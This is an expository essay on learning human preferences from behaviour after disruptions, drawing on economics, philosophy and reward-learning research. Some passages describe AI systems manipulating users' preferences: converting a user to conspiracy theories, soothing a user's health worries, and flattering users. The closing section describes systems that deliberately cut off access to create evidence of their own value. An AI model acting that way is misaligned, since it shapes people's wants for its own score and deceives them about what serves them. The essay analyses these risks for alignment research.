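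Larger trials since then have concentrated on mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election with others who left for only the first of those weeks. The study had over 35,000 participants, according to Northeastern University. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These gains are small, and better mood does not establish what somebody prefers, because people can knowingly accept a slightly worse mood to stay in touch.

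In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) came closer to an imposed shock by asking participants to install an app that blocked mobile internet on their phones for two weeks. In the group that began first, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161, then rose to 265 by a later follow-up. About a third of the reduction therefore lasted, much as in the first weeks after the payments in *Digital Addiction*, although this figure compares people with their own earlier use rather than with a control group. Participants could easily avoid the block. Only 57% installed the app, and a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks.

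People who agree to a break from social media often don't stop completely. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, participants who completed a week's detox cut their social media use from an average of 1.9 hours a day to 0.5, but 68% still used Instagram during the week. They had agreed to give it up a few days earlier, yet an observer might count their use as a preference for having Instagram.

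### Coming to like what is left

Relapse makes later behaviour look less trustworthy than what people say, whereas adaptation casts doubt on what people say while an option is missing. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people unknowingly adjust them to fit their limits. He distinguished this from learning, where the fox has tasted the grapes, and from deliberately training oneself to want less.

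Suppose a train line closes for six months, and in the fifth month a commuter tells a survey that the bus is better and the train was always stuffy. The commuter may have learned something or may be making the best of the situation. Elster argued that a want can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to do otherwise, and that preferences formed by a constraint tend to reverse once it lifts, while those formed by learning last. If the commuter takes the train the day it reopens, they were probably making the best of the bus. That explanation is unlikely if they are still on the bus three months later and switching back is easy. Being able to tell these cases apart is one of the better reasons for preferring later behaviour to statements made during a disruption, though it assumes that the adaptation wears off before the observer stops looking.

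Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considered people whose constraints never lift. Sen wrote that people in lasting poverty often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on their satisfaction will miss most of what they lack. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. Both concluded that public policy should consider what people are able to do and be, not only how satisfied they are. These women had no earlier arrangement to go back to, so the test that works for the commuter cannot be used for them.

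Critics think the idea of adaptive preferences lets outsiders dismiss too many preferences. In a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argued that fitting one's wants to what is possible is often sensible, and that a preference someone endorses on reflection deserves weight wherever it came from. Elizabeth Barnes pointed out that people use the idea to disregard disabled people who say their lives are good. Serene Khader argued that women who accept bad terms are often bargaining shrewdly with very little power and have not come to like the terms. Khader's objection is serious for a machine that learns preferences from behaviour, because the same behaviour could mean a woman wants nothing better or is waiting for a better offer.

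Choosing can change what people like. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected option less, mostly when they had no firm preference to begin with. This should have little effect on how a commuter compares the bus with the train during a strike, because they are not rejecting the train. But if the commuter is nearly indifferent on Friday, when both are available, and happens to take the train, that choice may help create the preference an observer later infers from it.

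### Experiences that change what someone values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul described experiences that teach people something they could not have known in advance and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is Paul's best-known example. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't tell how good it will be by imagining it, and the parent who later judges the decision will have different values from the person who made it.

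Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have applied this to policies that try to make people better off "as judged by themselves". If the policy changes the person, the earlier and later selves may disagree about whether it helped, even if both are sincere and well informed. Suppose a worker who preferred the office to home by one unit spends two years of lockdown at home with a new baby, and now prefers home by two units. The worker was right about their preference in 2019 and is right about it now, so the system has no mistaken belief to correct.

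Some philosophers think Paul overstates the difficulty, because people can ask parents what parenthood is like and can base their decision partly on values that having a child is unlikely to change. Most disruptions are much milder than having a child, but the longer and more frightening a disruption is, the less safe it is to assume that people's values have stayed the same.

### Patience after an earthquake

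Researchers find it hard to prove that a disruption changed people's tastes, because it usually also changes what they can afford. In *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026) found an unusually good case, the earthquake that struck the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009 and killed 309 people. The Bank of Italy was partway through a household survey that asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Their choices give a measure of patience called the stated discount factor.

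Molnar and colleagues studied households that had felt the earthquake but lost nothing, excluding those in damaged areas. They compared this group with households in the rest of Italy and with a smaller group that lived within 125 kilometres of the epicentre but felt no shaking. Before the earthquake, the stated discount factor averaged about 92 on a scale up to 100. Afterwards it fell by 5.5 points relative to the rest of Italy and about 6 relative to the nearby group, roughly the distance from the median to the 25th percentile of the national distribution. The fall had already appeared among people interviewed within weeks, and patience was still low in 2011 and 2013. It also looked low in 2020, but by then only 17 of the shaken households were left in the survey.

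People who are short of money also tend to say they would take the cash now, so the answers alone don't show that tastes had changed. Spending helps separate the two explanations. A household that has become poorer should spend less, or at best maintain its spending by saving less, whereas one that cares less about the future should spend more if it has savings to draw on. Among households with enough savings, those that had felt the shaking spent about €175 (11%) more a month on everyday goods than the comparison group with the same income. They saved less for seven years and fell from about the 57th percentile of liquid wealth to the 54th. None had received reconstruction aid.

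The change in stated patience is much better established than the change in spending. The earthquake shook only a few municipalities, so Molnar and colleagues checked how often they would find an effect as large if they assigned the earthquake to municipalities at random. An effect that large appeared 1% of the time for stated patience and 41% of the time for spending relative to the nearby group.

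Beliefs could also have changed. People who thought they might die soon would sensibly save less, but this would explain the whole effect only if a 40-year-old expected to live 21 more years instead of 42. Few people took out home insurance, so there was little sign that they expected another disaster. Patience fell most among people over 70 and people in poor health, which suggests that stress was the cause. Molnar and colleagues accept that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. Other disasters have had different effects. A study of the Indian Ocean tsunami found that Sri Lankan fishermen became more patient.

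A change in patience can look like a change in some other preference. Suppose a person who goes back to an old arrangement loses 10 units once and gains one unit a year. If each year counts for 0.92 as much as the year before, the total gain is 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5, and the person goes back. At 0.865, about where the shaken households ended up, the total gain is 7.4, and the person does not. An observer who assumed constant patience would conclude that the old arrangement had become less attractive, although its yearly advantage had not changed.

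### When the reward function changes

The theorem that lets an observer identify a reward from two environments requires the reward to be the same in both. If a disruption changes the reward, choices from before and after it reflect different rewards, and an estimate from the pooled choices may match neither. Suppose a commuter preferred the train by three units for 200 mornings before a long closure, prefers the bus by one unit for 20 mornings afterwards, and finds changing routes easy. They will take the train on about 89% of the 220 mornings. A system that fits one reward to the whole record will estimate that the commuter prefers the train by 2.1 units, which is wrong for both periods, and will book the train tomorrow even though the commuter now prefers the bus.

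Discarding the older data would improve the system's predictions, but whether this serves the commuter depends on why the change happened. The learning term *l* in the earlier model covered both corrected beliefs and new tastes. A corrected belief makes the old estimate obsolete, whereas a new taste means both estimates were right in their time. If the recent data come from a smoker's first week out of hospital, a system that discards the rest would predict the smoker's craving accurately but could mistake it for a preference.

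Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to allow for this. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the dynamics become

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

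which is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. So the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it without deciding whose judgement matters. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

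In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and the positive total will count as a benefit to him.

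Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which reward function should count.

| Rule | How the system scores what happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the person's reward at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | By the person's reward at the start | The person can't change their mind, and may end up miserable |
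| Natural shifts reward | By the rewards the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | In real time, but without altering how the person would have changed anyway | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the next moment only | The system is less capable, and influence that pays at once still pays |
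| Privileged reward | By one reward function chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every reachable reward function rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often the only such policy is to do nothing |

Some of these rules resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come close to final reward, which may be one reason they flatter users. Clickbait shows the problem with the myopic rule, because it raises engagement now and loses the user's trust later.

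Optimizing initial reward can work against a person whose preferences change, even though it seems safe because the system gets no credit for pleasing the changed person. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy and he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his first reward function will push him into poetry and keep him there against his later wishes. Retraining the system at intervals doesn't necessarily help, because somebody it has already influenced may ask for more of the same.

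None of the eight rules was designed for strikes or earthquakes, and two fit these cases badly. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing, so changes caused by an imposed shock count as natural. Under the natural shifts rule and the constrained rule, the smoker's craving, the Italians' impatience and the new parent's love of working at home would therefore be equally acceptable.

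The mathematics can't separate these cases either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same states and numbers can also describe an influence that looks desirable. If the example were about a child who hates piano practice at first and then loves it, instead of about conspiracy theories, many people would want the system to continue. Whether a change of taste is a corruption or an education depends on facts about how it happened and on a judgement about those facts, neither of which is included in the reward functions.

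### Earlier, later or reflective preferences?

Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. The case for refusing is the one Elster made famous with the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore whatever he shouted. People make such plans because they know how they will behave, as the users who set limits on their own phones did.

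The case for ordering the burger is that the later Alice has to live with the refusal and may have good reasons that the earlier Alice lacked, such as having recovered or found that the diet was making her wretched. An assistant that always sided with the earlier instruction would also hold the new parent to the office attendance they wanted in 2019. But if the assistant always follows later preferences, it gains by shaping them. Carroll and colleagues describe a version that learns to soothe Alice's worries about her health, because this satisfies her more reliably than nagging. Alice ends up contented, but in a way that would have horrified her earlier self.

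A person's reflective preferences are what they would want after calm thought with full information. Following them would mean helping a smoker who wants to quit whenever they think it over. They don't settle the choice between a person's earlier and later selves, because reflection starts from the values someone has, and a transformative experience changes those. The worker of 2019 and the same worker three years later disagree even when they are equally calm and well informed, so choosing when the reflection should take place still means choosing between them.

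The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that decisions give weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. This avoids letting one self decide everything, and it suits a machine because weights are easy to put into a formula. But someone still has to set the weights, and a future self's values can only count in proportion to how likely that self is to exist, which may depend on what the machine does.

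Kanwal and Tran would focus on how preferences change rather than on the preferences themselves. In their view, a system should limit its influence enough to prevent manipulation, and should support changes that rest on good information and that people endorse on reflection. This approach fits the hard cases better than any rule that picks a date, because it depends on how the nicotine, the fear or the baby affected the person's judgement. The difficulty about reflection remains, since a change has usually already affected the person who endorses it.

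Some of the disputes can be settled without a theory of the true self. The smoker wants to quit before the hospital stay, during most of it and again an hour after the cigarette, and wavers only while the craving lasts. A system that helps this smoker quit is therefore acting on what they want nearly all the time. The new parent's case is different because the change has lasted, and the parent no longer wants what they wanted as a worker in 2019.

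How long a preference lasts can't be the only test, because the results of a thorough enough conversion would also last. The cause matters too, and telling the person what caused the preference is one way to check whether the cause matters to them. Many smokers disown their craving because they know nicotine produces it, while parents who know that a baby changed their priorities are mostly glad of the change. If Bob learned that a machine had converted him because doing so raised his score, he might be appalled, or he might take it as further proof of the conspiracy.

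## Combining later behaviour with statements and in-shock choices

A smoker's purchases show the relapse, but an observer can learn about the wish to quit only by asking. Behaviour after a disruption also doesn't show, among other things, a person's reasons or their preferences about options they have never had. Statements and choices made during the shock can fill some of these gaps. Both also have flaws, so a system that uses them needs a common scale for weighing all three kinds of evidence.

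### What only statements can show

People can't return to an arrangement they never had, so their later behaviour can't show whether they would prefer it. They can still say so if asked. For example, a worker whose employer has never allowed four days a week at home can say whether four would suit them, and a family that has tried only emergency lessons can say what it would think of a well-planned online school.

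People can also give reasons, which are often hard to infer from their choices alone. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments. The doctors all practise family medicine, so an assistant that sees only the choices can't tell whether the patient values the explanations or the specialty. The researchers showed nine language models up to 40 choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always came with a superficial feature, such as formal wording. They then separated the two and asked what the same user would choose next. The models followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Explicit instructions to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but the models still did worse than chance. A sentence from the user about why they had made their choices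 could have shown whether the value or the superficial feature mattered to them.

People's statements can also express wishes about their own habits. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

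### How far can a system trust the answers?

Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias, and it arises because saying something is easier than doing it. People often say they would pay more than they really would, but they can also understate what they would pay, as they may have done in the surveys about giving up pay to work at home.

Answers also depend on the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare short routes taken by a vehicle that earns points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One route might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. Without changing the scoring rules, the researchers could shift people's answers towards either standard by displaying the relevant scores, by training them, or in some settings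 by rewording the question. Likewise, a commuter whose normally reliable train ran late might give different answers to "Which journey went better?" and "Which route was the better choice?"

People's answers also change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions over three to five sessions. The 404 participants in the analysis changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to adopt simpler rules, while others varied with no clear pattern. A system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore an answer that changed because the person was tired, and the answers alone may not show the reason for the change.

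These rates put a rough limit on how much evidence one answer can provide. Suppose a person's usual answer is always the true one, and they depart from it 20% of the time. An answer in favour of the bus then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If they depart from it 6% of the time, the ratio is about 16. Real answers are weaker evidence than this, because someone can also be consistently wrong about a bus they have never taken.

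In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, participants' written instructions predicted their later choices almost as well as their past choices did. Participants who departed from the standard theory of risk were harder to predict from either source, especially from their instructions. Such a person might, for example, take a sure prize over a gamble but prefer the gamble when the chances of winning either prize fall in the same proportion. However, the experiment took only about half an hour and the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones, so it can't show how well a statement made in the middle of a lockdown predicts behaviour two years later.

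Ellis and Huang also found that when the two sources led to different predictions, Anthropic's Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions. A designer who leaves a language model to weigh the two sources is therefore relying on a weighting they probably don't know.

### What people protect under pressure

An in-shock choice shows how a person ranks the options that remain. Suppose that during a ten-day strike, the commuter takes the bus on seven days and cycles on three. Under the softmax rule with σ equal to one, the bus is ahead of cycling by log(7/3), or about 0.85 units. If the system already estimates that the train is two units ahead of cycling, it can now estimate that the train is about 1.15 units ahead of the bus.

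This estimate is sensitive to how much crowding worsened the bus. If crowding made the bus one unit worse than usual, an ordinary bus would be 1.85 units ahead of cycling, and the train's lead over the bus would shrink to 0.15. The commuter could reduce this uncertainty by saying how bad the crowding was, so the statement and the in-shock choice are more useful together than either is alone.

Choices made under pressure can also show what people value in the option that is unavailable. A commuter who pays for a taxi to arrive by nine cares about being on time. Parents who paid private-school fees in 2020 because the local public school had gone remote valued in-person teaching enough to pay for it, although they were not directly comparing public and private schools in normal times.

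A disruption can separate features that normally come together, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did deliberately. On ordinary days the train may be both the fastest way to work and the only one with a seat. If a strike stops the trains and leaves a fast bus with standing room and a slow one with seats, the commuter has to choose between speed and comfort. But emergencies also create temporary needs. A household that buys a dozen bottles of water before a hurricane doesn't want a dozen every week.

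### A likelihood for each kind of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a way to put such different evidence on one scale. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so switching it off is evidence that they preferred it to stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

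To interpret a piece of feedback, the system needs the set of options C and a rule for what each option leads to, which Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function. The softmax rule then gives the probability of the person's choice c:

P(c | r) = exp(r(c)/σ) / (sum of exp(r(c′)/σ) over every option c′ in C)

Here r(c) is the reward of whatever c leads to. For the commuter, the three kinds of evidence have different options and different groundings:

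| Evidence | Options the commuter chose from | What each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Says the bus is better | The possible answers to the question | An ordinary journey, as the commuter imagines it |
| Takes the bus during the strike | Bus, bicycle, walking, working at home | A journey or day at home under strike conditions |
| Takes the train after the strike | Train and bus | An ordinary journey, less any cost of changing |

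A system can learn the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like paying more for fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, some such errors made no difference on average, but others led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. The worst results came when the best option was unavailable to the person and the person also had options that the robot had left out. An office mandate can produce this combination if the system assumes that staff could work at home when they couldn't, and doesn't know that they could swipe in and leave after an hour.

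The assumed noise level also affects what is learned. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this with simulations and real participants. Estimating the noise separately for each kind of feedback improved the results, while assuming that people were more rational than they really were could make them much worse. When people's choices were far from optimal, comparisons between two options were more informative than demonstrations.

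Later researchers have combined more kinds of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, and trained a separate reward model for each before pooling them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead infer a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, each with its own likelihood, which avoids having to set the weights by hand. Their likelihood for a stop depends on how much the person has lost so far by letting the robot continue. It would also suit a commuter who gives up on a replacement bus, and how long they put up with the bus would then be evidence as well. With a sensitivity of 0.1 and no fading of earlier losses, a commuter who loses one unit a day on the bus has a 39% chance of giving it up on the fifth day if they haven't already,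 compared with 10% for one who loses 0.2 units a day.

Metz and colleagues simulated their feedback from rewards they already knew, so their results show that the methods can work when people behave as the model assumes. A strike or a lockdown is harder to learn from because the observer also has to work out which options each person had.

### A worked example

Suppose a system starts with even odds on whether a person prefers the old arrangement A or the replacement B. The person says they prefer B, and the system gives this statement a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds are now 2 to 1 for B.

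The person then goes back to A, although nobody made them and it took some effort. In the switching-cost model, going back under these conditions had a ratio of 5.7 in favour of A. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

odds for A = 1 × (1/2) × 5.7 = 2.85

The odds are about 2.9 to 1 for A, a probability of 74%. The choice outweighs the statement, but without the statement the probability would have been 85%.

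If an employer had ordered the person back and they could not refuse, they would have gone back whichever arrangement they preferred. The likelihood ratio for going back is then 1, so the odds remain 2 to 1 for B, the arrangement they said they preferred.

The system may not know whether people were ordered to go back. Even a small chance of an order makes a large difference, because everyone under an order goes back, but few people choose to when it takes effort. In this example, if the chance of an order is above 15%, the statement outweighs the choice. A designer could therefore gain more from finding out whether there was an order than from refining the estimate of the switching cost.

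The noise level assumed for the statement also affects the final odds. Under the softmax rule, a ratio of 2 corresponds to σ of about 1.4. If the system assumed that people answer surveys much more carefully, with σ equal to 0.5, the statement's ratio would be 7.4, and the final odds from the same evidence would favour B by 1.3 to 1.

Choosing B during the shock would not change these odds unless the system had a link between A and the remaining options, such as the earlier estimate that the train was two units ahead of cycling.

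### When two pieces of evidence share a cause

Multiplying ratios in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the preference. Jeon and colleagues state this condition when they combine several kinds of feedback, and Baur and colleagues still rely on it, but it often fails in ordinary life.

Suppose the system asks the same question three times and gets the answer "B" each time. If it treats the answers as independent, each with a ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 8, which is enough to outweigh the evidence from the person going back. But if the person just remembers their first answer and repeats it, the second and third answers add no evidence, and the combined ratio is still 2.

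A statement and a choice can also share a cause. Suppose the commuter can switch routes freely, and there is an even chance that they wrongly believe the bus takes 50 minutes. If they believe this, they say the train is better and take it, whatever they would prefer if they knew the truth. If they don't, their statement and their choice each favour the option they actually prefer 73% of the time, independently. A statement or a choice favouring the train has a likelihood ratio of about 1.36 on its own. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.9, but the correct ratio for the pair is only 1.4, because the same false belief could have produced both.

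The correct calculation multiplies the ratio for the statement by the ratio for the choice given that statement:

P(statement and choice | preference) = P(statement | preference) × P(choice | statement, preference)

The second term is hard to estimate because it requires knowing how people tend to behave after making a given statement. Someone who has told colleagues that they love working at home may stay there partly to be consistent. A system could learn such patterns from people for whom it has both statements and later behaviour. Until then, it is safer to count several signals with an obvious common cause as little more than one signal.

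### Recommender systems that watch for repeat visits

Some researchers already use people's decisions to come back as evidence of lasting value. Kleinberg and colleagues give the theoretical reason with a model in which each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side decides whether to visit a platform and wants to stop after a certain amount of content. The impulsive side may keep scrolling regardless, and Kleinberg and colleagues call content that feeds this impulse "moreish".

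Let v be the average value of an item while the user is interested, and W the value of whatever else they could be doing. Let q be the chance after each item that they remain interested, and p the chance that an item keeps them scrolling on impulse. If they visit, the expected session length T and net benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1, q = ½ and p = 0, the user looks at two items on average and gains two units. Suppose the platform changes its content and sessions grow to three items. If the new content holds the user's interest for longer (q = ⅔), the benefit rises to three. If it is only more moreish (p = ½), the benefit falls to one. The platform sees the same session length in both cases. If p then rises to ⅔, sessions reach four items and the benefit is zero. If p rises any further, the user stops visiting, even though engagement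 had seemed to be improving until then.

Whether people visit at all is therefore better evidence than how long they stay, although it shows only that a visit is worth something to them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people differ in what else they could be doing, so those with better alternatives leave first. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. A survey also helps, because the gap between the time users want to spend and the time they do spend identifies p. In the example with p = ½, users want two items and consume three.

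Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, extend this idea to the timing of visits. In their model, each past visit, at time t′, makes another more likely for a while, and the rate of new visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′))]

μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse and the second is that of usefulness. α₁ and α₂ measure how strong each effect was after that visit. The model assumes that impulse fades faster. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in most of the experiments, only 2% of the effect of impulse remains after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the effect of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the visit times and the content of each session are enough to separate the two effects.

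The main evidence comes from simulated users who follow the model exactly. Even there, Agarwal and colleagues found that the separation failed when both effects faded at the same rate. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whatever their last visit was like, so a smoker's relapse would look like lasting value. They expect the method to give better information on average than engagement, but acknowledge that some people may keep visiting a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals.

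Real platforms treat repeat visits mainly as a business target. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. A recommender trained to encourage revisits increased clicks on revisited items by about 1% to 1.4%. This shows that a system can increase these clicks, but not that users were better off. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, includes the common assumption that higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but its model measures the effect of recommendations on viewing choices.

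Repeat visits are also hard to learn from. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), they are rare, they come late, and any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. The paper proposes rewarding within-session behaviour that tends to precede later visits. This makes learning easier, but the system again relies on the kind of momentary signal that repeat visits were supposed to improve on.

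None of these users lost access to the platform and then regained it, so their visits are more like the commuter's ordinary train journeys than the first journey after a strike.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which many people had used for over a year, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

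The protesters' statements are good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o highly, and they gave reasons that usage figures can't show, such as the warmth of the model's conversation. But they are poor evidence of how many people felt this way, because users who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post. The protesters also hoped to change OpenAI's mind, so they had a reason to put their case strongly.

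While GPT-4o was unavailable, subscribers could use GPT-5, try a rival or cancel. Those who cancelled showed that they didn't think GPT-5 was worth the price, but they weren't directly comparing it with GPT-4o.

Once GPT-4o was back, subscribers had to deliberately select it to use it, because GPT-5 was now the default. But the first people to switch back had barely tried GPT-5, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a fault in the system that chose between models had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. A subscriber who was still choosing GPT-4o in January, after months with access to both, gave much better evidence of a lasting preference.

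Only 0.1% of users were using GPT-4o by the end, but that figure understates its popularity among those who could choose it, because free users couldn't. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The other 98% would include people who preferred the newer models and people who never opened the menu. By then OpenAI had also released successors to GPT-5 that it said reflected the complaints about losing GPT-4o. Someone who switched to one of these may still have been right to prefer GPT-4o to GPT-5 as it was in August.

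So the protest and the usage figure are compatible, because a small group could have had a strong preference that most users didn't share. Even 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. The group's size matters to a company deciding which models to run, but for an assistant serving one member of the group, that person's own choices and reasons matter far more.

Neither source shows whether users would endorse their attachment to GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered people too much. Some users may have gone back for a style that helped them think, and others for praise they would rather not depend on. Talking with users about what they wanted from the model would be a better way to find out than counting how often they opened it.

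### How much weight should going back have?

The table shows how a value-learning system could adjust the weight. The ratios come from the earlier examples, so they show the size of the differences and are not values to build into a system.

| Condition | What the system finds | Weight of going back | What else to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The person could refuse | Depends on the other conditions | Reasons, if the motive is unclear |
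| | Someone else decided and refusal was impossible | None (ratio 1) | Statements, and choices the person still controlled |
| Cost of going back | Going back took effort | Strong (about 5.7) | Whether a cue or craving prompted it |
| | Staying with the replacement took effort | Weak (about 1.3) | Choices over later weeks, or by newcomers |
| Quality of the trial | The replacement worked as it normally would | Depends on the other conditions | Whether the person knows how it compares |
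| | The person tried only an emergency version | Weak (about 1.1 for schooling) | What they disliked, and a better trial |
| Changed tastes | No sign of a change | Usable with earlier evidence | Later choices, to check |
| | A lasting change that the person endorses | Strong for current wishes | Recent statements and choices |
| | A craving that the person disowns | Useful for prediction, weak as a guide to helping | Plans and statements made when calm |

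The conditions that determine how much weight a return gets as evidence of preference can't just be added together. If people were ordered to go back and couldn't refuse, their return gets no weight, however much effort it took and however good the trial was. A craving can reduce the weight to almost nothing. The system should therefore check for orders and cravings before it calculates anything else.

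### Systems that create their own disruptions

If returning to an earlier choice under the right conditions is good evidence of preference, a system that learns from it has an incentive to create those conditions. For example, a travel assistant could let a season ticket lapse, or an app could switch off a feature for a week to see who asks for it.

Researchers already design systems that choose what evidence to collect. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask for whichever kind of feedback it expects to be most informative, after allowing for the burden on the person. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a teacher picks both the feedback and the environments that will reveal most about a reward. Choosing environments is harmless in a simulation, but with a real person it could mean closing their usual route to work.

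The gain in information may be smaller than it seems, because few people go back. With even odds and a known switching cost of 2, a forced day on the bus followed by a free choice provides an average of 0.07 bits about whether the commuter prefers the train, and settling the question would take one bit. An ordinary morning provides the same amount, as long as the commuter decides afresh. The incentive to disrupt is greater when the system doesn't know the switching cost, or when the commuter follows a routine and ordinary mornings provide no new information.

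A more serious problem arises if designers reward the system for producing this evidence. Suppose a companion app scores a point whenever a user loses access, regains it and comes back. The app can raise its score by cutting off access for two days, and the user's relief will count as evidence of its value. The absence may create some of the longing that the app then measures. Kanwal and Tran warn that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, nobody can distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

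Even an assistant designed to benefit people in the long run might favour disruption. About one in 20 commuters displaced by the Tube strike seems to have found a better route, and the assistant could decide that this gain outweighed a few bad mornings. The other 19 would have had the bad mornings for nothing, and none of them would have agreed to it. Milder interruptions can also serve mixed purposes. The recommender in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) proposes pauses because users' interest declines with long use, but it is designed to keep them engaged over time. Kleinberg and colleagues would instead use breaks to see whether people leave once they have a moment to think.

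Designers could choose not to reward the system for evidence from disruptions it caused or could have prevented. That would remove the reward for staging them, but the information would still be useful to the system, so it would also need a rule against interfering without permission. It could instead run a free-ticket test like the one suggested earlier, offering bus tickets to commuters who have agreed to take part. Some would decline or forget, which would make the results harder to interpret than those of a strike, but anyone who disliked the bus could switch back to the train the same day.
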